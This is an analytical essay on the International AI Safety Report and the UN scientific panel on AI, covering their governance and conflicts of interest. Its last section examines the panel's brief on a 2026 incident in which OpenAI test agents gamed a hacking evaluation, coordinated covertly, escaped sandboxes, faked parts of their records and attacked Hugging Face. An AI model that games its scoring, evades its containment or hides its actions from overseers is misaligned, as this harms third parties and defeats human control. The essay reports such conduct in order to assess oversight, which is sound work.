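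The term "evidence dilemma" has also spread to the UN panel's first report, but Bengio co-chairs that panel, so this is weak evidence that the idea persuaded anyone new. It would be stronger evidence if a government changed a specific decision and cited a finding from the International AI Safety Report as the reason. No clear case of this is known, though officials seldom record which documents influenced them.

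### Which risks to cover

Seoighe had wanted a broader report in 2024, with more on education, democracy and human rights, but the second edition is narrower. It covers "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and no longer treats bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage as separate subjects. It also omits the first full edition's section on the "AI divide" between the few countries that develop advanced AI and everyone else.

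This choice matters to many of the countries that nominate panel members. In the foreword to the second edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for his country and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. A government with no AI company of its own may reasonably think the report now concentrates on the worries of countries that have them. The list of writers does little to reassure it, since only one of the 33, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, listed an employer based in Asia, Africa or Latin America.

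Bengio and colleagues reply that careful analysis is most useful where the science is least developed, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, cover the wider effects. They also kept chapters on jobs and on human autonomy. Their defence is good as long as the other bodies do cover those effects. A narrower report is quicker to write and easier to check, and many researchers and lawyers already work on bias and copyright. Leaving out the AI divide is harder to justify, because it affects whether poorer countries see the international assessment as theirs.

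### Evidence from the companies

The findings on biological risk depend heavily on AI companies' own assessments. A company raised its own risk rating, and companies decided that their tests could not rule out danger. Much of the evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI for hacking also comes from AI companies' security teams.

To avoid conflicts of interest, Bengio took no input from the private sector for the interim report, though the writers still cited company research. He then changed his mind because companies were doing so much of the work on both capabilities and safety. Eighteen companies reviewed the second edition. None was a Chinese AI developer, although one such developer, Zhipu, had reviewed the first edition.

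The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside the number of every reference published by an AI company, and of any preprint if at least half its authors work for one. This is simple and useful, and other assessments could copy it. But most officials will read the executive summaries instead of the full report, and the summaries have no references, so the asterisks don't appear there. The second edition's summary does sometimes name companies as the source, for example when it describes the extra safeguards against biological misuse.

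A company's admission that its product might be dangerous is more believable than a claim that it is safe, because the admission could drive customers away. The admission is still not neutral, because it also makes the product sound impressive.

### One chair

Bengio's authority over the text matters more because he has strong views on the subject. Since 2023 he has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed such concerns as "complete B.S." The report's senior advisers include Hinton but not LeCun.

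The climate panel would class this as a bias, and Bengio has balanced it to a fair extent. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who both doubt the more dramatic forecasts, are senior advisers, and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor helped write both full editions. The reports don't read like advocacy, and if anything, their passages on loss of control turned out to understate the risk.

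Bengio also has a professional interest. He is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer kinds of AI and could find it easier to raise money if governments took the risks more seriously. The second edition discloses this affiliation beside his name. The climate panel would also have a committee decide whether it was a conflict of interest.

According to the disclaimer at the front of the report, it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. That is odd, since the rules give him the final say on every word, but he probably has not used that power to impose his views. Having a single chair also makes the report quicker to produce and gives readers someone to hold responsible. Adding a co-chair who expects slower AI progress and publishing the review comments would answer most of the criticism without adding much delay.

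### No recommendations

The rules forbid the writers from recommending policies. This may frustrate ministers who read well over 100 pages hoping to learn what to do. China Daily quoted Clare as advising policymakers to make a priority of "trying to understand better this situation", whatever their views on particular policies.

Because the report makes no policy recommendations, China and the United States could both nominate panel members for the first full edition without accepting anyone's laws, and sceptics of regulation could help write it. Recommendations would have driven some participants away and given others a reason to dispute the evidence.

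In practice, readers still find advice in the report. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* said that existing safety measures were inadequate, which most people would take as an argument for stronger ones. The second edition has a heading stating that "layering multiple approaches" makes risk management more robust, and at least one journalist reported this as a recommendation. It is a finding about what works, and an engineer could reach it without any opinion on whether the law should require layering.

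The report could do more of this without breaking its rules. For example, it could include a table of three measures that governments are considering, such as compulsory outside testing, a delay between testing and release, and a duty to report incidents. The table could show what each measure would probably catch, what it would miss, roughly what it would cost and how good the evidence is. It would be equally useful to ministers who want less regulation and those who want more.

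## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Since February 2026, the United Nations has had a standing body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, that must report every year, whereas the International AI Safety Report has no guaranteed future. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

### The mandate

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, convened a temporary advisory group on AI, which proposed a scientific panel and a forum where every government could discuss the technology. The General Assembly created both on August 26, 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*.

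The panel's main task is to write an annual report that reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report has to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The panel may also publish thematic briefs, which are short assessments of one issue, whenever it sees a need. The first brief, published in September 2026, was about the hack of Hugging Face. The co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

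The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments meet with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make or enforce rules, and the panel's findings pass through both before they reach a government or parliament that can.

The resolution limits both bodies to "the non-military domain". The panel has therefore left out autonomous weapons, and it considers chemical and biological misuse outside its mandate when the military is involved. This boundary is awkward because the same AI agent might be able to break into both a hospital's network and an army's, and the panel is allowed to assess only the hospital break-in.

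### Choosing the members

Anyone could apply to join the panel during five weeks in the autumn of 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. Guterres recommended 40 of them, about one in 65, and the General Assembly approved the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Desmarais, in *UN creates first global AI safety panel*, reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. About 70 of the UN's 193 member states cast no vote.

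The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic competition. The panel cannot regulate, but the American worry has some basis because an assessment that most countries accept could make it harder for one country to refuse rules later.

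Two Americans serve on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members sit as individuals and do not represent their governments. The 40 members come from 37 countries, and no country may have more than two. That limit applies to nationality, not place of work. The panel's *Panel Members* page shows that the members from Iran, Italy, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal all work at American universities or companies. This makes the panel a little less global than its list of countries suggests, although a Senegalese scientist at Princeton may still know a lot about Senegal that her American colleagues do not.

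### What governments wanted

Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries during the talks on the resolution. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and a bigger part in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. In Cash and colleagues' terms, developing countries were mainly asking for legitimacy and richer countries for credibility. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance from the panel.

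Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that does not explain how the panel should make its rules of procedure. Member governments decide the climate panel's rules, but the AI panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to write its rules while producing a report.

When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on June 19, 2026, governments still expected different things from the panel. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and asked about financing, technology transfer and access to infrastructure. It also asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". China had voted for the panel, and Uruguay's statement on its behalf put far more weight on access to AI than on its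 dangers. India supported the bloc's statement and said risks should not become the panel's "sole focus".

The EU focused on the panel's independence. Its delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest, given that many members had links to technology companies, and how the report would show scientific disagreements. The EU also suggested nine topics for thematic briefs, including cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state groups.

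Bengio replied that the panel would make no recommendations, because recommendations would quickly politicise its work. This must have disappointed some of the countries that had campaigned hardest for the panel. The Global Dialogue was supposed to meet their need by letting governments discuss policy.

### Three months from first meeting to report

The panel first met on March 3, 2026 and had to report before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on July 6. Its members came from computer science, medicine, economics, philosophy and other fields, and most had never worked together.

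The panel's members divided into seven working groups, on the science of AI; its uses in society; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; individual and cultural well-being; and governance. Each member ranked the groups by how well the topics matched their expertise. All members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, which helped prevent overlap. In April the panel met in Madrid for three days and set up an editing group with at least one volunteer from each working group. Most members then had two or three online meetings a week.

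Ressa told reporters at the launch that the panel had written the report in about a month and a half, according to the UN transcript. The report, published on July 1, uses figures up to May. The UN had announced it as the first annual report, but the panel called it "preliminary" and postponed its first full assessment until 2027.

The panel's fast schedule limited outside review. Its account of its process mentions no outside reviewers, and in June Bengio spoke of "potentially" setting up consultations with other experts later. The disclaimer at the front describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where the panel presumably meant "unanimous", an error that a fresh reader might have caught.

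No single member could block the panel's report. In Madrid the panel agreed that each member would read the finished report and either sign off or refuse. It also agreed to print any refusal at the end of the report, but nobody refused. A similar rule had allowed Ireland's nominee to object in the first International AI Safety Report.

### What "broad consensus" means

The preliminary report, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), represents "a broad consensus among its members", but members don't have to agree with every point. Ressa told reporters it was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning the minimum that all 40 members agreed on.

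Her description doesn't quite fit the rule. If members can sign off on a report while disagreeing with parts of it, some passages may make stronger claims than some of them would. A member who found the warnings about catastrophe overdone could have accepted them in return for a strong section on health care. Members with graver worries could equally have accepted milder warnings than they wanted. The report does not record how many members doubted each finding, so readers cannot tell which happened more often.

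The panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement. Its report presents some conflicting results from different studies. For example, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Specialists disagree much more about how likely a catastrophe is, but the panel's summary gives neither a range of estimates nor a description of the opposing camps.

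### Testing and control

The panel's first main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI agents could complete doubled every four to seven months.

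The panel explains why such scores are hard to interpret. A model's training data may have included the answers. A model may also score so close to 100% that the test can't distinguish it from a better one. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and might then hide a dangerous ability. The companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that the companies choose to share.

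The executive summary states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that agents have already violated instructions. It contains no reassurance about loss of control like the one in February's International AI Safety Report. Leaving this out looked wise when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face later in July.

The panel also warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gave no probability and used no fixed scale like the climate panel's, so a minister cannot tell how likely the 40 experts thought such outcomes were, or how good they considered the evidence.

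In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted Ressa as saying that the risks to societies, security and "our species" were "too high". That judgment goes beyond the report. How much risk is too much depends on what people value and what they would give up to avoid it, and the resolution leaves such judgments to governments.

The report is also only partly independent of the International AI Safety Report, which it cites for several of its central points, such as that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. An official who reads the same warning in both should not treat it as two independent findings.

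### Who builds AI and who can use it

The UN panel covers inequality much more extensively than the International AI Safety Report does. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. According to UN figures that the panel cites, 118 countries take no part in the main international discussions on AI governance.

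The panel argues that access to AI is not enough. A country may use foreign models every day without being able to test them, adapt them or stop the owner from withdrawing them. AI that helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease saved many patients' sight because clinics were ready to treat them. In another example, a translation system turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a sentence about intravenous insecticides in Tigrinya, a language spoken by between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

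Examples like these probably do more for the panel's standing in poorer countries than another page on frontier models would.

### Where the panel found too little evidence

The report lists seven areas in which the panel could not draw confident conclusions. On biological and chemical weapons, studies show that AI is reducing the expertise an attacker needs, but the panel could not judge how large the risk is. It was also unsure how AI will affect jobs and whether savings on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth.

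There is also little evidence on whether rules and voluntary commitments work. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that few people measure their effects. This gap matters particularly to governments choosing between binding rules and voluntary tests, as the United States was that autumn. The panel only reviews existing research, so it cannot fill the gap itself, but it could tell universities and research funders which comparison would be most useful. For example, it might ask for a study of incidents before and after a country made outside testing compulsory.

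### Independence from governments

The panel's 40 members promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The UN does not review or approve their findings and governments do not negotiate the wording, so officials have no formal way to change it.

Informal pressure is harder to exclude. Guterres chose the list of candidates and governments voted on it, so members who want a second term may need the support of both. Some members also hold official positions. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Japan is one of the panel's donors. Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics and works for Sberbank, a state-controlled bank. Promising to ignore instructions may be much riskier for someone in Moscow than for a professor in Finland.

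There is no sign that any government changed the report, but the panel's schedule depends on governments. The panel has to deliver in time for their Dialogue, so its members had three months instead of a year.

### Members who work for technology companies

Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse for Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel for Meta and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. Another member, Román Orús, co-founded Multiverse Computing, an AI and quantum computing company. No member lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

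Like the industry experts on the ozone panels, these members know things the others may not, such as how a company decides a model is ready for release. But the UN panel's work often concerns Meta's products, and the climate panel would treat a job at Meta as a conflict of interest on that subject.

The preliminary report has a page on open-source AI models, which anyone can download. The page describes Meta's Llama models as "powerful" and also names Google's Gemma, Sberbank's GigaChat and Alibaba's Qwen. Employees of the first three companies sit on the panel, as does Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. The passage may be fair, since most of these models would appear in any survey of the field and the same page warns that developers cannot withdraw them if criminals misuse them. But the report does not say whether those members drafted the passage, commented on it or stayed out of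 the discussion. A line at the end could have settled this, for instance by stating that Nickel checked the description of Llama for mistakes but did not help decide what to write about the risks of open models.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the panel for defining AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design and train them. He traces the wording through earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU, and argues that each one obscured the developers' role further. He acknowledges that elsewhere the panel blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. Although a definition of a machine need not name its makers, the panel would lose nothing by including them, and the wording matters because officials often copy definitions into laws.

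### The donors and the secretariat

The report acknowledges money and in-kind help from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. The Omidyar Network is a philanthropic organisation founded by Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The panel has not said how much each gave, or on what conditions.

Bengio asked the General Assembly in June to keep paying for meetings like the one in Madrid. The panel relies on a few donors, and having to ask for money between reports makes it harder for the panel to risk upsetting them. Funding it from the UN's regular budget instead would be difficult because, as Guterres complained at the launch, member states do not always pay their contributions in full or on time.

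The UN provides the panel's staff, and this was contentious from the start. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and donors, and governments wanted a group drawn from several agencies to run the panel's secretariat, not the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, is also Guterres's envoy on technology, so he promotes UN policies on AI while his office supports a panel that is meant to be independent of the UN.

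Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, but on content they answered only to the panel. Another nine UN officials served as rapporteurs.

A few passages in the report are still convenient for the UN. The panel assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this kind. It calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. It also writes that a global AI fund, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" poorer countries. The members may sincerely believe all of this, and many governments agree with them. But these passages come close to recommendations. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the panel's own proposal and objects that a country could build data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud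 services and models.

### The critics and the panel's safeguards

A week after publication, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden set out the fullest criticism so far. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that outsiders could not check the panel's independence because it had published neither its members' interests nor its method for choosing priorities and resolving disagreements. They wrote that they had no evidence of improper influence and did not doubt the members' integrity.

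One of the researchers, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory group that proposed the panel, so the critics did not want it to fail. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it too had received money from the Omidyar Network.

They argue that the panel criticises companies for testing their own products and then relies on evidence from companies and organisations close to them. This is largely right. The panel's reference list does not mark company sources, whereas the International AI Safety Report marks them with asterisks. They also think the panel's report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harm that existing systems do. This is less convincing, because most of the eight main findings concern inequality, human rights, public information and the conditions that make AI useful.

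Tucker and colleagues made five proposals:

- Publish the method for weighing evidence and reaching conclusions.
- Publish records of how the panel prepared the report.
- Show disagreements openly and use calibrated language.
- Publish members' interests and the donors' amounts and conditions, with a standing committee to handle conflicts.
- Pool donations, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

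The fourth is the most urgent and among the easiest. Members have already filled in disclosures, and the panel could publish them within weeks. The second has a drawback, since scientists may speak less freely if they expect a record of the meeting to become public. Publishing drafts and comments instead of conversations, as the climate panel does, would avoid this.

Ressa described the panel's safeguards to the General Assembly in June. Members disclose conflicts of interest continually. The panel has confidentiality arrangements, defined roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can attend its meetings or see its documents. If anyone suspects undue influence, members discuss it among themselves. These measures may work well, but most of them also keep outsiders from finding out whether they do.

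In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a September 25 investigation for the British newspaper *Byline Times*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the newspaper, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. Such ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding, but under the climate panel's policy, acknowledging a conflict would be only the first step towards resolving it.

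As of early December 2026, the UN panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure, a conflict-of-interest policy or any member's declaration. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their objections in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. In fairness, the panel is less than a year old and its members have other jobs. But it has written a report and a thematic brief, and a short conflict-of-interest policy would have taken much less work than either.

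### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments had five days, including a weekend, to read the report before the Dialogue opened. On its *Preliminary Report* page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French. Delegations with few technical staff, whom the panel particularly wanted to help, had the least chance of studying the report in time.

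Estonia and El Salvador chaired the meeting on July 6 and 7, and the panel expected more than 30 of its members to attend. At the launch, a journalist had asked Ressa why the panel did not recommend an international body to check new models before release. She answered that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". But the Dialogue had no power to prescribe anything, and no commitment governments made there seems to rest on a finding from the report.

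The AI for Good Global Commission, another UN-backed body, was due to hold its first meeting in the same city a day after the Dialogue closed. The International Telecommunication Union, which helps staff the scientific panel's secretariat, had created the commission. Common Dreams reported that its co-chairs were Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and that the head of Amazon was a member. Governments had tried to keep technology companies away from the scientific panel, but the commission gave the companies' leaders a more direct way to be heard at the UN.

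The panel gained attention in New York. On September 23, two months after the Hugging Face hack, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. On November 23, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

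It is hard to know how much the panel contributed to this call. Guterres had already told governments "do not wait" when he introduced the report in July, and he had been asking for guardrails on AI for years. The summer's break-ins by AI agents would probably have prompted a similar appeal without any report. There is no clear public case of a government changing a law, a budget or a vote because of the panel's findings.

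Guterres steps down at the end of December 2026, after ten years, so he will not be in office to see whether countries meet his deadline. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of his successor is critical for the UN's work on AI. The panel's next annual report is due before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, which leaves governments about six months to agree on a framework. They would need the cooperation of the United States, whose delegate told the General Assembly in February that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

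## The UN panel's rapid assessment of the 2026 Hugging Face breach

The UN panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. That Saturday, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. The panel published an assessment of the breach on September 21, as its first thematic brief, rather than leaving the subject for its 2027 report. The brief is a good test of how fast an international panel can work and how much the quality of its assessment suffers when it works quickly.

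### How the agents got in

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", to prove that it had succeeded. Each agent ran in its own sealed environment, or sandbox, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate. Some agents were given tasks that the test's designers had not realised were impossible.

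The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal tool. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They soon worked out the flags without doing the tasks, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

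As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added this check to the scorer, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents altered its public models or software, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the agents also did not copy themselves to outside computers. Their models kept running on OpenAI's machines, where the company could still switch them off.

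### Ten weeks from attack to assessment

The dates below come mainly from METR's report and from *'Warning shots' for AI*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that regards loss of control as the world's most pressing problem.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents set up their main message board | – |
| July 11 | Agents begin attacking Hugging Face | 0 |
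| July 16 | Hugging Face reports an intrusion | 5 |
| July 21 | OpenAI confirms that its agents were responsible | 10 |
| July 29 | Outside investigators arrive at OpenAI | 18 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports | 46 |
| September 21 | The UN panel publishes its brief | 72 |

The brief came out just over ten weeks after the attack began and almost nine weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The panel had less than four weeks to work with the two August reports, which contained most of the detailed evidence.

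### Where the evidence came from

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not investigate the breach itself. Its web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists the sources as disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research.

The account of events before and after the attack depends on OpenAI. According to the panel, agents had been getting round network restrictions since May, had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and had broken into parts of OpenAI's own systems. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in at OpenAI, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. That report contained almost none of the agents' own words, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained about in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem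 Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything.

The numbers of agents and messages, and most of what outsiders know about the agents' reasoning, come from METR. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The roughly 1,300 transcripts of agents' work were far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully faked part of the record.

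METR reached its own conclusions, but OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR said that, apart from the removals the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings. These disclosures make the report more believable, but an official who reads "independent investigation" in a UN brief would probably assume that METR had more freedom than it did.

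Wider research supports the brief's more general claims, which a single incident at one company could not establish. One such claim is that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it is doing.

### Three conditions for losing control

The panel uses a broader definition of loss of control than the International AI Safety Report does. Under the panel's definition, an incident can count even if people later stop it.

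In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to act on it and "an environment that allows it". He said all three had been present that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents did attack a real company, but they were taking a test when they did so.

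Two of the conditions are easy to confirm. The agents broke into Hugging Face, so they were capable of it, and the sandboxes failed to contain them, so their environment allowed it.

It is harder to show that the agents had a misaligned goal. OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks honestly, but they looked for any way to get a passing score, which researchers call reward hacking. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it went beyond their assigned tasks, so they were probably not just confused about what OpenAI wanted. The press release also warns that current training can lead agents "to adopt goals of their own", but a passing score was OpenAI's own measure of success, so most of the agents' behaviour looks like a distorted pursuit of OpenAI's goal rather than a new one.

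The best evidence for something more is that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. This evidence is ambiguous because, according to METR, some of these agents had already treated their own tasks as spoiled, so they may have had little to lose.

The panel separates what happened from what might follow, and gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It argues that although people stopped these agents, more capable ones may be better at hiding and at finding loopholes, so this success does not show that people could stop them too. It adds that uncertainty about the future is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable. METR's report supports this caution, because the investigators did not know why so many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12. If nobody ended them deliberately, the incident is even weaker evidence of human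 control.

The reasoning is sound, but "no assurance" of control gives a minister no idea how likely a disaster is. The International AI Safety Report's findings on biological weapons have the same weakness. Unlike the summary of the preliminary report, the brief at least acknowledges that some experts find human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. The UN panel could have gone further by using the climate panel's vocabulary, perhaps expressing high confidence that these agents went beyond their assigned tasks and much lower confidence about how often current training produces agents that do.

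### Negligence or a misaligned goal

On October 6, Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had turned corporate misbehaviour into "a technical mystery". They argued that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their account, the company gave its agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few rules, so the agents took harmful shortcuts. They said the brief's wording shifted blame from the company to its software, citing the phrase "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory was the internal tool the agents used for messages). They also asked why the panel chose a case about agents for its first brief, when it could have treated the breach as an ordinary failure of secure design. Recorded Future, a security company, had similarly called the breach a governance failure and noted that the hacking techniques were largely familiar from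 attacks by people.

In its press release, the panel says the "immediate lesson" of the incident is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". In the brief itself, the panel attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment" and argues for several layers of protection because neither alignment nor technical controls work perfectly.

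Still, the critics are right about the emphasis. The sentence about overlooked practices does not say who overlooked them, and "an environment that allows it" makes a series of decisions at OpenAI sound like circumstances outside anyone's control. The press release then turns immediately to the agents' goals, which it calls a "more insidious and grave concern".

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that this was "not a case of misalignment". The attack would not have happened if OpenAI's July agents had reliably stopped when a task was impossible, even in the same insecure sandboxes. Secure sandboxes would also have prevented it, so any sensible engineer would want to fix both problems.

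Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar view of its own accident. During the institute's hacking tests in July, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute improved its sandboxes and monitoring, and separately investigated how alignment failures had contributed (AISI, 2026). Tucker and colleagues suspect that companies describe such behaviour as startling to make their models sound powerful. The institute has no such commercial motive because it doesn't sell models, but it may have an interest in attributing some of the blame to the model.

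The critics also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as if it revealed the agent's intentions. The panel noted that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the sake of the group. The panel should have kept to its own rule there. This does little to weaken the main finding, though, because hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face whatever their messages meant.

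Tucker and colleagues prefer liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it. The brief discusses liability but notes that it can be hard to prove what caused the harm or decide what counts as reasonable care, and that losses can be too large for one firm to cover. For the July breach, the critics have the stronger argument, because everyone knows which company ran the agents, the damage was small, and courts have plenty of experience with firms that fail to secure dangerous equipment. The size of losses is a much more serious problem in a catastrophe, since a bankrupt company cannot pay its victims, and the threat of a lawsuit may not deter a firm that expects to lose everything anyway.

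### The price of speed

The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders could have it during the General Assembly's High-level Week, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). One sign of haste is that the press release quotes a panel member, Qinghua Lu, saying almost the same sentence twice in a row.

The lack of review matters more than the lack of editing. Neither the press release nor the web page mentions any outside scientific reviewers. The climate panel's two main rounds of comments take about 16 weeks, longer than the time from the attack to the brief. A reviewer with a background in accident investigation would very likely have asked who had overlooked the basic security practices.

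The investigation was also unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explained in advance that METR's review would be brief and limited to set questions. A full inquiry would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought this could take weeks or months and that narrower investigations could provide basic facts sooner. The panel therefore explained how training can produce misaligned goals before any outsider had established how it did so in this case.

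*OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) appeared on September 17, four days before the panel's brief, so the panel had almost no time to compare the new cases with the July breach. Kobie also reported OpenAI's plans for a framework for disclosing misalignment.

Waiting for the panel's next annual report would have delayed the assessment until May 2027, ten months after the attack. OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved by then. Politicians were also already responding. The breach had led to questions from the US Congress and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, as 80,000 Hours recorded. British ministers and MPs were debating the breach two weeks before the brief appeared, and the White House announced its voluntary agreement with AI companies eight days after the brief.

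On balance, the panel was right to publish in September, because the facts about what the agents did were already fairly firm. The explanation of why they did it was less certain and could have followed a month later. The panel could have first released a short factual account that marked which statements only OpenAI could vouch for, and sent the rest to a dozen outside specialists, including a few critics. Even five days of comments before September 21 would have been better than none.

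### Headlines and the Security Council

The press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and many news outlets focused their stories on the word "unravelling". The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) did also report that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity.

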